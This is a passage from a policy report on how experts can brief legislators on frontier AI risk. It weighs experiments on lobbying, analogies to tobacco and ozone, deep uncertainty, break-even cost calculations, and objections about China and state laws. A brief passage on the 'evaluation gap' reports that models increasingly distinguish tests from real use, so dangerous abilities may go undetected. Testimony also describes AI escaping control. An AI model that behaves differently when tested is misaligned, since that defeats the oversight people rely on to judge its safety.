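The quality of the evidence matters too. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an online experiment by Daniel Bergan and colleagues with 232 elected local officials. Support for a policy rose by about one point on a seven-point scale among officials shown strong evidence, drawn from several large studies. It barely changed among those shown weak evidence, such as a single small study or a news story. The policies included contentious ones, such as rent control and stand-your-ground laws.

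Officials answer a survey in private and face no consequences for their answers, but a legislator who accepts a finding may still vote against the bill because her party or her voters oppose it. Lee's survey also used questions that experts had largely settled, while experts on AI still disagree about many of the largest risks. His results therefore apply more to well-established facts about AI, such as the result of a replicated test, than to forecasts.

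There is evidence that officials act on research when the decision is theirs alone. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Santini, reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs after learning them. In a second experiment, the researchers told some mayors about studies showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

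A reminder letter is cheap and brings in money, researchers had already tested it, and a mayor can order it without persuading a majority. No comparable studies yet show that audits of AI developers prevent disasters. Advocates could still learn from the experiment that officials respond to evidence that a particular remedy works, since AI briefings seldom include such evidence.

Only one of these studies took place in Congress. Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested a program called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration in 96 congressional offices during 2019, in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. The program's staff asked each office what it was working on and what it needed to know about child and family policy, then arranged meetings with researchers who had the relevant expertise and had trained for this work. The control offices received only publicly available research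 materials.

Afterward, the offices in the program rated research 7 percent more valuable for understanding issues, but not significantly more valuable for making specific decisions or arguing a case. Crowley and colleagues also report that 23 percent more of these offices introduced a child or family bill containing research language. About 65 percent of all the offices introduced such a bill, so the gap was roughly 72 to 58 percent if the 23 percent is a relative increase, or 77 to 54 percent if it is in percentage points.

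The trial counted a bill as using research even if the bill only called for a study, and it did not measure support for any existing bill. Crowley and Scott were evaluating their own work, since their university, Penn State, says they co-direct the program. The trial's most useful lesson for AI experts is that the program met with an office to ask what it needed before choosing an expert to send.

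### Four experiments that found nothing

The evidence is less encouraging when the person providing the information wants the legislator's support. For *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer worked with three lobbyists on four experiments in two state legislatures. In each one, the lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators facts about a bill or budget item that he or she wanted them to support. The table shows how many then supported it publicly.

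| Experiment | How the lobbyist gave the information | Form of support | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016 | In person | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Northern state, 2016 | Email | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Northern state, 2017 | Email and post | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Northern state, 2018 | Email | Tweet | 0% | 0% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Repeating the information did not help either. Legislators who received it in both 2016 and 2017 supported the northern lobbyist's budget items 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for those who never received it.

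Part of the conflict with Zelizer's result comes from what the experiments measured. Few legislators tweeted about the budget items in any condition, so there was little support to observe. In the first two northern experiments, the lobbyist emailed both groups to ask for a tweet, and the groups differed only in the research report. Those experiments tested whether a one-page report adds anything to a request, which is a narrower question than whether lobbying works.

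The 2016 southern experiment, in which Zelizer and a disabled veteran each briefed legislators, is a closer comparison because it used in-person meetings about veterans' bills and measured cosponsorship. After adjusting for differences between the bills, Camp and colleagues estimate that the veteran's briefings changed cosponsorship by -1.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about -5 to 3. The interval rules out a gain as large as the one in Zelizer's first experiment, but not a gain of two points.

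Camp and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than a lobbyist. Legislators signed 26.7 percent of the bills that Zelizer briefed them on, about ten points more than the comparison group, but by chance he had been given more than his share of the briefings on two popular bills. Adjusting for this reduces his effect to 4.0 points, with an interval from about -2 to 10, so it is not distinguishable from zero.

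Timing may also matter. The lobbyists approached legislators when the text was largely settled, but Hall and Deardorff's theory suggests lobbyists are most useful earlier, when an office needs help with drafting. The setting might matter too. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Christian Grose and coauthors in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by meeting them in the capitol. Advocates in Washington can't simply copy this, because congressional ethics rules bar members and aides from accepting most meals from lobbyists.

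The experiments are consistent with a modest benefit from neutral, face-to-face briefings on unfamiliar bills, and little or none from information emailed by an interested party. An AI advocate who visits an office to promote a bill is in much the same position as the disabled veteran, and her subject is more divisive. She would probably see less than the five-point gain in Zelizer's first experiment. She might do better by asking a bipartisan group, such as the House's AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, to host the briefing and choose a speaker who has no stake in the bill.

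## Explaining how uncertainty about AI differs from earlier cases

A legislator can accept every test result in a briefing and still ask why Congress should act before AI has caused a catastrophe. Advocates often answer by comparing AI to tobacco, whose makers kept asking for more proof. Opponents usually compare it to feared harms that never happened. These analogies are useful because legislators already know the older cases, but each fits AI only in part, so an expert should know where her analogy fails before an opponent points it out.

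### Five earlier hazards

| Hazard | Has anyone observed the harm? | Can anyone measure its rate? | Do experts agree? | Who holds the evidence? | How fast does the hazard change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Yes, in millions of smokers | Yes | Yes, by 1964 | Outside doctors and the companies | Slowly |
| Ozone depletion | Not until about a decade after the prediction | Yes, with instruments | Yes, by the late 1980s | Mostly public scientists | Over decades |
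| Climate change | Yes | Warming yes, some extreme outcomes no | On the cause, less on the size | Mostly public scientists | Over decades |
| New drugs | In trials, before sale | Yes, except rare side effects | Usually, after trials | The manufacturer, which must show regulators | The molecule stays the same |
| Nuclear power | Yes, in a few accidents | Roughly | On the physics, less on rare accidents | Operators and regulators | Slowly |
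| Frontier AI | Fraud and cyberattacks yes, catastrophe no | Some abilities in tests, not catastrophe | Not on the largest risks | Mostly the developers | Within months |

The strength of the evidence about AI depends on which hazard a bill addresses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and from the use of AI to exploit software vulnerabilities. For risks that may come with future abilities, the evidence comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. An advocate who says "AI is like tobacco" should therefore specify which AI risk she means.

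Tobacco is a poor match for an AI catastrophe because the harm from smoking was visible and countable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. Nobody can compare countries that had an AI catastrophe with countries that did not. The better parallel is that tobacco companies knew things about their product that outsiders did not, and AI developers also know the most about their own models. But tobacco companies publicly denied the danger of smoking, while several heads of AI companies have warned about the danger of AI. The report also states that it does not attribute the tobacco industry's motives to AI developers.

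Ozone is a better example of acting on a prediction. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut use of the gases in 1987, while researchers were still working out its cause. However, Molina and Rowland's prediction rested on chemical reactions that others could reproduce in a laboratory. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a model ten times larger than today's will be able to do.

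Climate scientists also predicted harm before anyone could detect it, and some of that harm may be irreversible, as harm from AI might be. Private companies did some of the research. According to Bommasani and colleagues, ExxonMobil's own scientists projected warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. The analogy is weaker on speed because the climate changes over decades, so scientists can collect better data while legislators argue. AI models can change substantially between a bill's introduction and its first hearing.

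Drug trials show what good measurement looks like. A company gives a drug to one group and a placebo or standard treatment to another, then compares them. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. The 2025 trial of beginners in a biology laboratory used this design, so researchers can test some AI risks this way. But a drug has a few approved uses and its molecule does not change, whereas people use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks and its developer keeps updating it. Researchers also cannot run a trial of an event that would happen once and kill millions.

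Nuclear engineers face a problem closer to that one, because the accidents they fear most are rare. They estimate the chance of a meltdown by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. If a reactor design has a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, 400 such reactors would have one case every 25 years on average. AI researchers have no comparable failure rates, and some users may try to make a model do harm. Skeptics can also use this analogy, because critics of nuclear regulation argue that costly safety rules led utilities to keep burning coal, which killed more people through air pollution than reactors did.

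### Deep uncertainty

A car insurer doesn't know which customers will crash next year, but it can use records of past crashes to estimate how many will. Deep uncertainty, by contrast, exists when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also applies the term to disagreement about how a system works and how to value the results.

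Experts on AI disagree in all of these ways. Some expect AI systems to speed up AI research so much that humans soon lose control of them, while others think slow adoption by businesses and governments will limit AI's effects. Even two people who agreed on a 1 percent chance of extinction could disagree about how much medical progress to give up in order to reduce it.

Forecasts of how soon AI will bring major change differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario AI 2027, predicts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

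Some researchers also estimate the chance of disaster. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes extinction, and Dario Amodei has estimated a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". These estimates describe different events over different periods, so an expert should not average them for a legislator.

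Axios notes that a researcher may give a "10 percent" chance of AI catastrophe as shorthand for enormous uncertainty rather than as a measurement, but the public hears it as it would hear the odds of a plane crash. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to such estimates because there are no past cases to check them against. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarizes their comparison with insurers, who base their prices on accident records. The objection is sound, but it does not show that the probability is near zero. A legislator who rejects every estimate still has to vote, and a vote against a bill also rests on a guess about the danger.

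*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that basing policy on forecasts can go wrong in two ways: people can't agree on a forecast and do nothing, or they settle on one too confidently and their plan fails when the future turns out differently. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that relying on predictions when the future is so uncertain can undermine trust in experts. One reason is that an opponent can attack the prediction without discussing the rule. For example, a senator who is told that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 can oppose yearly audits by disputing the date, even though the case for audits does not depend on it.

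### Opposed testimony in the Senate

On 6 December 2023, senators heard two very different views at a forum on "doomsday scenarios" that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues convened.

Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to control AI smarter than humans. Bourgon (2023) told the senators that if developers build such systems before learning to align them with human interests, "the most likely outcome" is human extinction. He argued that AI usually surpasses people soon after matching them at a task such as chess, so it would probably do the same at science, persuasion and gaining power. He added that developers can't ensure a more capable system would pursue the goals they intend, because they don't understand how their models work, and that less intelligent beings have a poor record of controlling more intelligent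 ones.

Bourgon asked for a federal office with the power to license frontier development, a registry of advanced AI chips, and an international agreement not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. He also acknowledged that AI systems at the time posed no existential threat.

Hodan Omaar (2023) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, told the senators to be wary of "grandiose, uncertain claims". She compared fears of "God-like AI" with fears about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it opened, two physicists calculated that it could produce black holes if space had extra dimensions, and some people worried that one might swallow the Earth. The collider created no dangerous black hole, and Omaar argued that it would have been a mistake to stop physics research to avoid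 that risk.

Her analogy fails on one important point. Physicists knew that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and other bodies with even more energy for billions of years without destroying them. Nobody has a similar record for machines smarter than people. But Bourgon's reasoning from chess is also weaker than it may sound. Chess has fixed rules and the winner is known immediately, so a program can learn from millions of games against itself. A program can't practice running a laboratory or gaining political power in the same way, so progress there could be much slower.

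Omaar wrote that the senators could not know which experts were right about the future but would need to contend with it anyway. She doubted that an international panel modeled on the one for climate change would help, because there was still so little research on AI safety that any consensus might be fragile. Instead, she proposed an institute that would develop tests for human-level AI, watch for its arrival and prepare a response.

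Bourgon also wanted the government to receive the results of dangerous-capability tests, but he would have made the tests compulsory, while companies would have joined Omaar's institute voluntarily. Legislators who can't judge which of them is right about extinction could still see that both wanted someone outside the companies to monitor them.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice that policymakers face when AI changes faster than researchers can study it. Acting early risks entrenching ineffective or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to their work, including nominees from over 30 countries. It recommends no particular policy, which makes it easier to give to a skeptic.

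More research alone will not remove the dilemma. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. A careful study may take more than a year to design, run and publish, so its results describe models that people no longer use. The 2025 biology trial had this problem.

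Tests also poorly predict how models will perform in real use, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Models now distinguish tests from ordinary use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected until after release. But good test scores often overstate how useful a model will be in practice, because real tasks are messier. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep much of the relevant information private.

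Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to illustrate the risk of waiting. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988, a graduate student released a program to count connected computers, but it got out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. By then, the insecure design was hard to replace. A skeptic can draw the opposite lesson, because early laws are also hard to replace. A compute threshold written in 2026 could remain in force long after computing power has stopped being a good indicator of danger.

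### Whether to demand proof first

Several prominent opponents of California's SB 1047 asked for stronger evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, and other members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, later argued that government should depart from existing rules only once it understands AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines.

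*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks. It argues that the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what they can easily measure, and many academics who study AI have received money from the industry. Past experience is also a poor guide to disasters that have not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, but nine successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent.

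Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. This is a good reason to ask who is calling for more evidence and what they already know, but it does not prove that today's skeptics are wrong. Tobacco companies asked for proof they already had in their own files, while Lofgren had no equivalent files. The historical cases are also selective, because people remember the warnings that came true better than those that did not.

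The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' argument distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, for example by forbidding a release. Process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring documented risk assessments. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which help produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, third-party risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one of these, a national AI institute, as of February 2025.

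*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, seems to take the opposite position. It says that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before legislators adopt "highly committal" policy. It proposes listing the ways AI could cause harm, studying the marginal risk of each, listing the possible policy responses, and then drawing up a blueprint that matches responses to conditions. For example, legislators might agree now that a developer must meet stricter security standards if its model can take over a well-defended network in repeated tests. A skeptic and the bill's sponsor would then both know in advance what evidence should change the skeptic's vote.

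Casper and colleagues find these goals too vague because existing reports could arguably meet them. They also object that the article did not disclose five authors' ties to AI-related companies. A note later added to the article disclosed, without naming the companies, that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

The two camps are closer than they appear in this dispute. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues write that evidence-based policy does not have to wait for observed harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would be destructive. They too recommend more transparency and better reporting of harmful events to learn more.

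In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for putting most of the effort into resilience, which means making society better able to withstand AI's failures and misuse, whatever developers do. For example, a government could help hospitals fix software flaws faster, which would also protect them against human hackers. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Licensing, for instance, could leave a few companies in control of AI and fewer people able to build defenses.

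In his book *Permissionless Innovation*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that governments should allow new technologies by default and restrict one only if there is a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. Until then, he says, courts and existing laws can deal with problems as they arise. He opposes the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious threat before scientists are certain of it, because he thinks planning around the worst case will also prevent many of the best outcomes.

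Resilience works best against frequent, limited harms, because people can learn from each one. It helps much less against a harm nobody could recover from. So the disagreement with Bourgon is largely about whether there will be time to correct AI's first serious failure. A legislature can pursue both approaches by funding better hospital security and requiring incident reports in the same year.

### A break-even calculation

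A simple formula can show what two people who disagree about a rule are really disagreeing about. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe over some period without the rule, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of that expected loss that the rule prevents, and *c* the rule's cost over the same period. The expected benefit is *p* × *r* × *L*. The rule pays for itself if this exceeds *c*, so the break-even probability is

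*p* = *c* / (*rL*)

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a rule would prevent 30 percent of the expected loss. If the rule costs $1 billion, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the chance of catastrophe is above 1 / (0.3 × 100), or about 3.3 percent. If it costs $10 billion, the chance must be above about 33 percent. A legislator who thinks the chance is 5 percent and one who thinks it is 40 percent should both support the $1 billion rule, but only the second legislator should support the $10 billion rule.

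These numbers are illustrative, and a skeptic could dispute all of them. The cost should include delayed products and lost competition as well as the auditors' fees. The 30 percent is a guess, because no study has shown how much audits of AI developers reduce the danger. If the cheaper rule prevented only 3 percent of the loss, its break-even probability would be 33 percent too. If the rule made a catastrophe more likely by giving people false confidence, it would not be justified at any probability.

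The size of the loss matters just as much. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in property damage. A rule that costs $1 billion would not recover its cost by preventing 30 percent of a $1 billion loss, even if that loss were certain. It would need to prevent several incidents or much larger ones.

At the other extreme, if extinction counts as a loss of $1 quadrillion (a million billion), the $1 billion rule is worth its cost at a probability of about one in 300,000. But the same would be true of almost any other rule that someone claims would slightly reduce the chance of extinction, including two rules that contradict each other. Arguments from enormous losses therefore do little to help a legislator choose between bills.

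The formula also leaves out the legislature's option to wait and learn more before deciding. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at zero and an equally credible expert puts it at 40 percent, for an average of 20 percent. A year of research would show which is right, but a tenth of the danger falls within that year. The table shows each rule's expected net benefit in billions of dollars, using the same loss and the same 30 percent.

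| Rule | Adopt now | Wait a year, then adopt only if the second expert is right |
|---|---|---|
| Costs $1 billion | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Costs $10 billion | −4.0 | 0.4 |

Waiting is clearly better for the expensive rule because it avoids spending $10 billion on a danger that may not exist, but it makes almost no difference for the cheap rule. Different assumptions would change the results, but the pattern supports skeptics who want to delay a ban and advocates who want modest rules now.

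Waiting helps only if someone learns something in the meantime. If the two experts still disagreed as much after the year's research, postponing the cheap rule would reduce its value from 5.0 to 4.4, and the expensive rule would still not be worth adopting. In this example, a duty that reliably produced the missing evidence would be worth up to $400 million for the decision on the expensive rule alone, even if it prevented no harm itself. Real research is seldom so conclusive, so the true value would be lower.

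### Rules that produce information

Reporting and testing duties may appeal to people who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who expects one wants early warning, while someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can support the same duties because they expect the reports to show that.

Researchers with different expectations about AI have already agreed on some policies. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with forecasters they disagree with. Both groups support developer transparency, independent audits and government capacity to track AI, even though one expects superintelligence to be possible within a decade and the other expects gradual change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by an international group of researchers, also asks frontier developers for "evidence-generating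 reporting infrastructure".

Legislators, however, may not share researchers' professional interest in more data. No experiment has tested whether skeptical legislators prefer information rules to other frontier AI rules. Republicans in the small 2021 survey of state legislators were more open to monitoring companies than to formal regulation, which is mildly encouraging.

Some skeptics will see a reporting duty as the first step toward a ban. Casper and colleagues answer that the reports would lead to stricter rules only if they persuaded legislators, who should be free to act on what they learn. That is a reasonable defense, but it also confirms the skeptic's suspicion that reporting could lead to stricter rules. An advocate who hopes for stricter rules later should say so. She should also be able to say what results would lead her to support loosening the duty, because a skeptic has little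 reason to trust a process that can only tighten the rules.

Rules meant to produce information can also fail to do so. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about documents an opposing lawyer could later use against them. Such advice gives engineers a reason not to record the dangers they notice. Bourgon identified a similar problem with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report the results of their safety tests but did not clearly require them to run any. A company that feared bad results could test less. A useful reporting rule would have to specify which tests a developer must run and let someone outside the company check the results.

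## Answering the main objections

Opponents of frontier AI rules mostly rely on six objections. Each combines factual claims with value judgments, and evidence can test only the factual claims.

| Objection | What evidence can test | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| The United States would lose to China | How far ahead American developers are, and how long a rule would delay them | How much danger to accept for a larger lead |
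| Rules would slow innovation and burden small firms | What compliance costs, and which firms a bill covers | How much progress to give up for safety |
| Fifty state laws would conflict | Whether a company can obey all of them at once | Whether one state should set a standard for the rest |
| Existing law is enough | Which duties officials and courts can already enforce | Whether to prevent harm or compensate for it afterward |
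| Large laboratories want to shut out rivals | Who bears the costs, and which provisions the companies sought | How much market concentration to accept |
| Government lacks the competence | Agencies' staff and past record | How much power to trust officials with |

### Handing the lead to China

In May 2026, President Trump canceled an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it. "We're leading China," he told reporters, and he did not want anything to get in the way of that lead. The order would have created a voluntary program for the government to test powerful models 90 days before release. Two weeks later, he signed a version that shortened the period to 30 days (Sheehan, 2026, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*).

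Suppose a senator tells an advocate, "If we restrain our companies, we hand the lead to China." Her sentence contains five claims:

1. American companies are ahead.
2. The rule would slow them enough to lose that lead.
3. Regulation has a large effect on who leads.
4. China would not restrain its own companies.
5. Losing the lead would be worse than the danger the rule addresses.

She may be right about some of these and wrong about others, so the advocate should ask about them one at a time.

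The first claim is probably true, but estimates of the lead vary. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. Ted Cruz put the lead at about six months. The advocate can accept the shortest of these estimates, because the second claim depends much more on the rule than on the size of the lead.

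Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander, also roughly estimates what safety rules cost. Two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, so Alexander budgets $25 million for a large company to do similar work. That is 0.1 percent of a $25 billion training run, his low guess for a future model. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for possible later rules, such as outside audits. If tenfold computing power equals one to two years, a 2 percent increase in costs equals about three to six days.

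This result depends heavily on how much training costs. For a $1 billion run, the same $25 million would be 2.5 percent of the cost. Allowing ten times as much to cover delay and staff would raise that to 25 percent, or five to ten weeks. The table uses Alexander's original figures and Cruz's six-month lead.

| Rule | Possible delay | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, disclosure and audits that add 2 percent to training costs | 3 to 6 days | 2 to 3 percent |
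| A compulsory 30-day test period before release | Up to 30 days | About a sixth |
| A 90-day suspension of the leading developer | Up to 90 days | About half |
| A one-year pause by all American developers | A year | Twice the lead |

The two middle rows may overstate the loss. A company can train its next model while officials test the last one, and its American rivals would keep working during a suspension. But delays could compound if the delayed model was helping researchers build its successor.

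On these figures, the senator is right about a long pause and mostly wrong about audits. The advocate should concede the point about a pause without being pressed. Even Dario Amodei, who wants slower development, warns in an essay Qian quotes that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. Speaker Mike Johnson likewise tied his warning about China to a moratorium, according to WYSO.

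China's history is evidence against the third claim. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to register and test generative AI models before releasing them to the public. The tests include thousands of questions on sensitive topics, and a model must answer at least 90 percent "correctly". Sheehan reports that some companies waited months for approval and others gave up on generative AI. Yet over the following years, Chinese developers largely caught up with American ones. Sheehan doesn't credit the rules for this, and argues that capital, talent and computing power matter far more than policy. Nobody can know how fast Chinese companies would have advanced without the rules, but heavy regulation did not prevent them from becoming competitive.

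Chip sales could affect the American lead over China much more than audits. Astral Codex Ten cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that letting China buy advanced American chips could cut the US computing advantage from 10–30 times to about 2 times. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. The advocate can ask whether the senator supports stricter limits on chip sales. If she opposes both chip limits and audits, the American lead is probably not her main concern.

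The evidence on the fourth claim is mixed. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in May 2026 Chinese regulators told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior, and that the government has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. In October, China proposed restricting exports of its most advanced models, which The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* predicts will hamper Chinese laboratories. Companies already have to register such exports while the government considers the draft, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

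But these measures don't mean that China would join a slowdown. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that China's rules mostly target political and social risks, and that its companies are trying to speed up. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards bodies released in 2025, covers loss of control and misuse for weapons, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that it isn't binding. When American executives called for slower development in September 2026, the state newspaper China Daily described this as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) reports that Chinese technology and policy circles were more skeptical than hostile.

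An advocate for audits doesn't need China to agree to anything. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks a binding agreement with real force is probably impossible for now, and proposes that each country reduce AI risks because its own security requires it. If an American model might help someone attack an American hospital, the United States has a reason to test it whatever China does. The advocate can also point out that rules protecting model weights would make them harder for Chinese spies to steal.

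The fifth claim is mostly about values. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. The advocate should ask the senator the same question. If the senator says three months, they can discuss whether a particular rule would leave a lead of that length. If no lead would ever be enough, evidence about delays won't change the senator's mind. The advocate can't show that a small lead will never matter, because if AI begins to improve itself very quickly, a few weeks might decide who gets the most powerful systems first.

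### Innovation and small firms

Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that excessive regulation had left Europe "woefully behind in key digital sectors", according to TechTarget's *State AI law moratorium shapes congressional debate*. His argument is strongest when it concerns products and companies that never get created, because they don't appear in compliance budgets. However, Europe was behind long before its AI Act's duties on frontier models took effect in 2025. It also has less venture capital and more fragmented markets than the United States, so comparing the two can't show how much regulation contributed.

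The concern about small firms is easier to check. The *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, finds that neither the California nor the New York law is written to cover small developers. Their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, reports that the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations in May 2026. The true number is probably higher, because developers seldom publish the figures needed to estimate it.

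Cost estimates often concern rules other than frontier AI regulation. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates that AB 1018 could cost a firm between $2 million and $6 million over ten years. That bill would regulate automated decisions in ordinary businesses, and its definitions are so broad that a state agency warned it might cover Excel workbooks. A skeptic may be right to oppose AB 1018, but the estimate is weak evidence of what SB 53 costs.

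*How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), examines a proposed federal reporting rule that is closer to the frontier bills. Officials estimated that the rule would require 333 hours of work in the first year. AEI got estimates of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours from three AI models. This method is weak because the models had no records from companies that had complied. Even the highest estimate is only about seven months of work for one full-time employee. None of the estimates includes the cost of a delayed release.

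Some opponents warn that developers will move elsewhere. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so there has been little time to see whether they do. Developers would not avoid the RAISE Act by leaving New York, because it covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, according to FPF's comparison. The more realistic concern is that investors will put their next data center or start-up in another country.

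Sometimes the advocate should support changing the bill. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objects that Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the government nationalize a model it considered too dangerous, so fewer people would want to build the best model. An advocate who wants only the bill's testing program should check whether the text allows nationalization and, if it does, ask Hawley to remove that provision.

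### Fifty different state laws

Representative David Joyce, an Ohio Republican, told the same subcommittee that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January 2025, and that their definitions, requirements and enforcement varied widely. Lori Trahan agreed at the hearing that a patchwork of state laws was bad for businesses and consumers, although she opposed the moratorium on state laws.

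Most of those bills never became law. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) counts 1,065 state AI bills in 2025, of which governors signed 219. States that Trump won in 2024 passed 62 percent of the new laws. Of the 56 bills that would have regulated private companies generally, only six had passed by July. Winters and Weiland wrote for the Consumer Federation of America, which supports regulation. They chose the narrow count of 56 because it best represents what opponents fear, but it leaves out rules for single industries that may still be expensive.

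The existing state laws for frontier developers differ more than they conflict. CSIS finds that they generally require developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess the model's risks and take measures to reduce them. A company that reports every serious incident within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. The laws would conflict only if obeying one state's meant breaking another's. If a company can point to such a case, the sponsor should fix it.

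When developers comply with the strictest state's law everywhere, that law can set a standard for people who never voted for the legislators who passed it. Illinois, for example, requires outside audits, and a developer that wants to operate there may have to run its whole business accordingly, including in Texas. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained to NPR about a "creep of blue state laws" that amounts to a national standard. Congress could solve this by preempting state laws, but only if it agrees on a national standard.

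### Whether existing law is enough

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute testified in May 2025 that existing consumer protection laws can address harms from AI. In the strongest version of this argument, fraud, negligence and hacking are already unlawful whatever tools people use, and Congress should legislate only when someone identifies a gap. The Take It Down Act filled such a gap for sexual images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. Joyce cited it at the hearing as a narrow response to a specific harm.

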